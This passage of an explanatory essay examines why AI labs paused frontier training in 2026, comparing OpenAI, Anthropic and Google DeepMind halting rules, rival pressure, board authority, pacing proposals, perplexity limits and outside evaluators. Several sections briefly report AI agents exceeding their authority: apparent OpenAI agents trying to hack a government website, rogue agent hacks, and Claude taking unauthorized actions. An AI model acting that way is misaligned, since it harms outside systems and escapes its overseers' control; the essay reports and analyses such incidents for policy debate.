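OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it resumed training three days later. The restart therefore can't have depended on a long record of safety cases under the new system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

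### Who decided, and at what cost

OpenAI's announcements nearly always say that "we" decided. They don't make clear whether the advisory group recommended any of the stops, whether the leadership changed a recommendation, or what the board's committee did. One minor exception is the incident report, which says that staff ended the September run by hand. An outsider can't tell whether the framework's chain of decisions worked or a few executives just agreed to stop.

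When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments that kept safety decisions under the control of its nonprofit parent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over the restructuring, argues that those commitments cover the kinds of choices employees made after the July breach, including how quickly to resume training once they had partly fixed the problem. If so, the nonprofit would have to answer for the speed of the restart as well as for the breach.

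OpenAI hasn't given a figure for the cost of the pauses. It wrote in August that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later described its halt as a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Its only figure is for monitoring, which it estimates takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, a lab that adds this monitoring can run its models about 83% as much as before. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to pass the cost directly to its customers.

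Monitoring may be a greater burden than the pauses, because it continues after they end. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, but it can delay every later model that builds on the stopped one. That delay matters most to a lab when a rival is about to release something better.

Outsiders could see that a breach had happened at Hugging Face, and they could eventually use Astra, but they couldn't check whether a training run had stopped, which jobs had restarted or whether the new controls were in place. OpenAI promised in August to let government agencies and selected safety organizations test Astra, but testing a model's abilities doesn't show whether its developer paused another run. The AI evaluator Transluce did find signs that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when Condon reported it.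 Such evidence appears only after a model has reached systems outside the company.

### A dangerous model or a disappointing one

A lab that says it stopped a run for safety may have stopped it because the model was disappointing or because the lab was short of chips. All three look like a delay from outside. A drug company that blames slow recruitment for ending a trial is giving a neutral reason. Citing danger is more flattering to a lab, since it implies that the model is very good.

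*The Price of Safety Claims* (2026) argues that earlier warnings from AI labs felt like showing off at a product launch, since a lab might publicize an alarming test and delay a release by only two weeks. It says OpenAI's August announcement was different because the company had stopped training, kept its largest run on hold and left many jobs waiting to move to safer systems.

The pauses are better evidence than a warning, provided that they happened. Even if they did, a lab loses little by stopping a run that is going badly, and it can cite safety as the reason. Suppose that labs stop 40 large runs, ten because they are dangerous and 30 because of weak results or too few chips. If labs blame safety for ten of those 30, only half of the announced safety pauses are genuine. A chip shortage is particularly easy to disguise, because a lab can stop a run, use the chips to serve paying customers,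 and say it acted out of caution.

OpenAI also had reasons to care how the delay looked. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, were both preparing for expected stock market listings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the pause by saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Investors would probably rather hear this explanation than that a new model was disappointing. But lying to them just before a listing would be risky, since many employees would know the truth.

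Weak results are an unlikely explanation in Astra's case. OpenAI published strong test scores on September 1 and released the model within weeks, so customers could soon judge it. This evidence is much less informative about the large RL run, which was for future versions. That run could have had technical as well as safety problems in August without anyone outside OpenAI knowing. OpenAI restarted the run after new requirements were in place, which fits its account, but a lab that had spent those weeks fixing a bad run could give the same account.

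The evidence that safety motivated the July and September stops is stronger. Each followed an incident that made OpenAI look careless, and the July breach led two members of Congress to propose a law that would let the government order an AI system shut down. A company looking for a flattering excuse would be unlikely to choose a report in which its own automatic stop had failed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) shows that OpenAI wasn't the only lab to stop training in response to such incidents. Safety was probably the main reason for all of OpenAI's stops, though the evidence is weakest for the largest run.

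Labs have also reportedly delayed or dropped models that fell short of expectations. In April 2025 Meta announced Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, while still training it, and said it beat leading rivals on several science and mathematics tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it did poorly in internal tests, and that leaders of the company's new AI lab had discussed dropping it for a different model. In 2023 OpenAI reportedly gave up on a model called Arrakis that ran less efficiently than the company had hoped.

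Meta gave no public restart condition for Behemoth, and much of what outsiders know about the decision came from unnamed employees. OpenAI gave reasons for its 2026 stops, and most of them had conditions and an end. These disclosures are useful but easy to imitate, since any lab can write a restart condition for a run it doesn't expect to resume. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model that OpenAI refused to resume in September would have been excellent, or whether it was a poor model that the company was happy to abandon.

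An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could better tell whether a run stopped for safety or because it was going badly. If it stopped for safety, its scores should have been on track beforehand, and it should later resume from roughly the same point. If it was going badly, its scores should have been below target, and the lab will probably change the training method or start again. Records of chip use would show whether the freed machines sat idle, moved to safety work or served customers. The draft guidelines would make some of this possible because they call for records that nobody can alter afterwards.

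A training run is cheap to resume because developers regularly save the model's state during training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Saving each one, along with the extra information needed to continue training, takes about 16 bytes, or about 32 terabytes for the whole model. Storing that much data costs less than $1,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices. To resume, a lab can copy the files back onto its chips, whereas Britain had to guard and maintain its Nimrods to keep them, and researchers restarting a shelved drug may have to manufacture it again.

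In the earlier rule for shelving, the cost S is tiny here, and W, the extra value of restarting with what the lab kept, is large at first. W falls as newer methods and rival models make the saved one less impressive, so a weak model shelved for a year may not be worth resuming. For a dangerous model, the low cost is a drawback, because anyone who steals the files can use the model without repeating the training, and executives who regret a stop can reverse it without rebuilding anything. A pledge never to resume training a model is also hard to verify while a copy exists.

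## Rules for the next pause and the problem of rivals

A rival's new model may be enough to make a lab's executives restart a paused training run. Most large AI developers have written rules for when they would stop, and some of these rules now depend on what other developers do.

### Halting rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published policies of twelve developers. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for halting a release, and Cohere had neither.

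Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions of their policies that METR read. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. "The Trust" means the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
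| Trigger | A model that could automate AI research, plus a condition about rivals | A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body, which must approve a safety case before general release |
| Who can waive the rule | The same two people, by judging the risk acceptable. The board and the Trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on rivals' risks | In effect the same body, by judging the remaining risk acceptable |
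| If a rival goes ahead | The duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer has a significant lead | Google notes that its security measures work fully only if other developers adopt them |

A Critical Capability Level is the point at which a model could cause severe harm if Google added no safeguards. According to ConductAtlas, which summarizes company policies, safety cases must be approved before general release, so approval may come long after the training that created the danger. Under the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards, Google could pause further work or add other protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the current version an improvement but calls its governance section thin, because Google still relies on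 its own judgment with little outside accountability.

Anthropic's trigger is more specific. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if computing power and efficiency together normally give a ninefold gain each year, the yearly gain would become 81-fold.

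Even then, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until it does at least as well. Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely case, in which a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. In cases like that, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Because both promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, Anthropic is freer to continue when it is uncertain about them.

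This gap already matters. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing from November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold on its own. Both statements can be true, but they leave room to argue about whether Anthropic has a highly capable model yet. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else was close.

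### From the 2023 pause commitment to the 2026 policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its central commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

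By then, Anthropic had loosened several details of its policy. In October 2024 it replaced its fixed tests, which it said could miss new risks or be too cautious, with a general argument that a model was far enough from the danger level. It also doubled the time between full assessments to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to Claude Opus 4, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been sensible on its own, but they all made the policy easier to satisfy.

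On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the most significant update so far. Several news sites reported, largely correctly, that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. In the new policy, Anthropic says it can't commit to following its own safety recommendations for the industry unless others follow them too.

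The reports need two qualifications. The earlier promise wasn't fully unconditional, because a footnote in the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also didn't rule out pausing, and in April 2026 it added a sentence making clear that it could pause whenever it thought best. But any company can do that, so the added sentence doesn't help Anthropic's staff or rivals predict when it will pause.

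Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. According to Firstpost, the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

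Critics replied that Anthropic had built its reputation on being willing to stop. Futurism wrote that the change contradicted the company's whole reason for existing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the earlier versions with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but argues that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that it judges reasonable itself. He adds that Anthropic sometimes changed the requirements when they were inconvenient.

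A promise is worth little if Anthropic would break it under pressure, and admitting this is more honest than keeping the promise on paper. But the company gave it up just as its models were approaching the threshold that would have tested it. A kill criterion is supposed to prevent such late revisions, even when there are good reasons for them.

### How a rival undoes a lone stop

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, helped build a system that became LaMDA, which Google presented in May 2021. According to The Wall Street Journal, they pushed for a public release, but executives refused because the chatbot didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two left that year and founded a rival, Character.AI. Google let small groups try a restricted version of LaMDA in 2022.

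On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had a million users within five days. Google's managers declared a "code red", and The New York Times reported in January 2023 that the company planned to speed up its safety reviews and reconsider how much risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, in February and opened it to the public on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had begged the company not to release it.

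LaMDA still had its faults four months later, but Google's executives had changed their minds about what they stood to lose by waiting. Before ChatGPT, Google had lost some publicity and two good researchers by holding LaMDA back. Now it might lose its position in search. Waiting also no longer protected many people, because the public was already using a chatbot with similar faults. Google had other reasons to hold back too, including its reputation and the risk that a chatbot would draw people away from search ads. The case is an example of a stop ending because of a rival, but it isn't evidence that the stop was right.

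Futurism recounts Amodei's story that Anthropic also held back a powerful model in the summer of 2022 because of its risks. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and that one lab's release was enough to end the others' restraint. If six labs decide independently and each has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all six do is only about 26%.

A lab can find it pointless to stop alone even if it cares about other people as much as about its profits. Suppose two labs could each release a product that would earn $10 billion in total and cause $12 billion of harm to other people, whether one of them sells it or both do. If both stop, it is worthwhile because they give up $10 billion to prevent $12 billion of harm. If only one stops, it gives up its $5 billion share and prevents no harm. A lab that gives equal weight to its profits and to harm to others should therefore stop only if it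 thinks its rival has less than about a 29% chance of going ahead.

The result assumes that the harm is the same however many labs go ahead. That is fair for a chatbot that spreads false information, since people can get such a chatbot from either lab, but poor for a model that might escape its developer's control. If two labs each run a separate 1% risk of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 2%, and one of them can halve it by stopping. Kaplan's claim that stopping wouldn't help anyone is therefore too strong for some of the risks that Anthropic worries about most, unless its rivals would become more reckless without it.

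Rivals may also copy caution, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that competitors became more interested in a safety practice when job candidates told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. Events in August 2026 modestly support this. When OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require one, according to Axios. Within two weeks, Anthropic had paused some training as well. But a simpler explanation is that Anthropic was responding to its own model's behavior, as the title of Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) suggests. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job.

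### Who could overrule a pause

Even a lab with good rules needs someone who can enforce them. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a company, and its investors had no vote on the board, so formally nobody could overrule the directors.

Three days later, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. By the night of November 21, the board had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

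A law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that the dismissal came from a loss of trust, not from worries about safety or the pace of development, so this wasn't a failed attempt to pause. But a board that ordered a long pause against the wishes of the staff could face the same threat. The employees knew how to build the models, and another company was ready to give them the computers they needed. A short pause in one training run would be less provocative, and a board would be in a much stronger position with the staff's agreement.

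At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can order a pause and end it. The officer is a member of staff and probably couldn't resist the chief executive for long. Fortune's report on the company's October 2026 filing to go public describes who has authority over them. The Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. Through a company of their own, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

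Public shareholders therefore couldn't vote to end a pause. The board could end one, most simply by replacing the chief executive, so the Trust could do it indirectly by choosing different directors. The Trust could also impose a pause this way, but it would be slow. Under the policy, the Trust can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports but can't itself halt a training run. The Trust's control over the board has no end date, although amendments could change it.

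Like the members of a drug trial's monitoring committee, the trustees have little to gain from the project. But they are further from the data and rely on briefings from the company. They have never publicly opposed the founders over a major decision, so nobody knows whether they would win. Most of the staff could still leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do, and they might leave over a dangerous training run as readily as over a long pause.

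Investors' reaction to one delay was encouraging. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend and may explain some of the rise. Six weeks is also much easier for investors to accept than a year.

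### Proposals to slow down together

If stopping alone fails because of rivals, the obvious remedy is for rivals to slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found the proposal short on specifics. One critic quoted in the article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, didn't believe Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

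In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and Kaplan signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. That difference probably made the letter easier to sign.

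Amodei's November essay is more detailed. He proposes a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, which Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, summarizes as five rules:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers could block a release or an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
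- A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one.
- A model that passed a capability threshold couldn't go further without matching gains in safety and security.

He rejects a general pause because he thinks it would be impossible to achieve, would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states get ahead. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse.

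*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on shared safety standards and on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one.

| Proposal | What someone would measure | Who would check | Who could grant a waiver |
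|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter | Left for the new mechanism | Left for the new mechanism | Left for the new mechanism |
| Amodei's law | Whether a model is significantly more powerful, and whether its safety has kept up | Agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside the labs | Probably whoever could block the model |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Whether a model "advances the frontier" | Anthropic | Anthropic |
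| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI exceeds human ability | The labs, under shared standards | Not settled |

### How much a waiting period would slow a lab

A 60-day wait would delay research by less than 60 days, because the lab could keep using its older model. Suppose the new model would let the lab work twice as fast. In 60 days the older model does what the new one could do in 30, so the lab loses 30 days. If the new model were only 20% faster, the lab would lose 10 days. The delay is therefore longest when a new model speeds up research the most, which is when the people checking it most need time. With a new model that doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day version of the wait would delay the lab by only a week.

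The rule would also need a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the law required a wait whenever a model was at least 20% more powerful than the one before. A lab could double its model's power through five successive 15% improvements without waiting. The Pentagon could once avoid a cost breach in a similar way, by adopting a new estimate. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait would close this loophole.

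### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki has suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the words that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, about the same as choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is precise, takes little compute, and has no maximum score for models to reach, as an exam does at 100%. A shared limit might bar labs from going below a certain perplexity until they show that they have adequate safeguards.

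Kaplan responded on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Labs now get many of their gains from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in 2026.

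He also considers the measure easy to game, because a lab could stay within a limit by making its model look worse at prediction. In the earlier example, the lab could halve every probability the model assigns and spread the other half evenly over the whole vocabulary. The two probabilities would fall to about 1/4 and 1/16, and the perplexity would double to about 8. But the model would still rank the possible words in the same order, so its most likely answers wouldn't change.

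Limits on computing power also have problems. Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's law. A combination of measures, including tests of how much a model speeds up real research, would be harder to cheat. But it would also require more judgment, so it would matter more who made the decisions.

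### Outside evaluators and waivers

METR's work at Anthropic is an early example of what outside evaluators can do. Over about 11 weeks in late summer and fall 2026, its researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' skill at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of this speedup to AI itself. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although the companies give it free use of their models.

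METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published this, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Outsiders with good access had independently reached a similar view, though the timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

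The public still has to take most of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where the removals mattered. It also found that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so even full access may not settle whether a lab has passed a limit. Amodei's testers would have the power to stop work, which METR did not, so a lab would have more reason to argue with them.

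The secret Soviet biological weapons program showed that rivals need this kind of checking as much as the public does. An evaluator inside each American lab could confirm to competitors that the lab was really pausing, without revealing how its models worked. This would not help with a lab in a country that refused to admit evaluators.

Labs will probably also cite foreign rivals as their main argument for waivers. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. A lab facing a 90-day wait could say that the country would lose a quarter to half of its lead, though the real delay would be shorter because research would continue with the older model. Officials would find the argument hard to refuse. A defense ministry waiting for the new model would have the same conflict of interest as the Pentagon has when it certifies its own over-budget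 weapons. A safer law would have one named official who doesn't need the model decide on waivers, require written reasons for each one, and make every waiver expire.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of regulatory capture over his November plan, meaning that an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection in September. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

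The leading lab does gain something from a slower race. If every lab waits 60 days after each new model, the labs' ranking is less likely to change, and the leader keeps its customers for longer. Testing and evaluators also cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they are a heavier burden for a newcomer that has just reached the frontier.

Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-interest. The rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with federal rules alone to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely have asked for one lenient national law and immunity from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and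 lawsuits but argues that Anthropic's safety standards are still badly inadequate.

The charge is strongest against the parts that labs would control themselves. Anthropic decides which models trigger its 14-day wait, and Altman and Brockman's limits would depend on an agreement among the largest developers. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law, which is one reason Anthropic, as quoted by Gizmodo, asks for a "lawful, verifiable" mechanism. If a public body chose the measure, checked the results and decided on waivers, a leading lab might still benefit from the rules but would find them much harder to bend when they became inconvenient.
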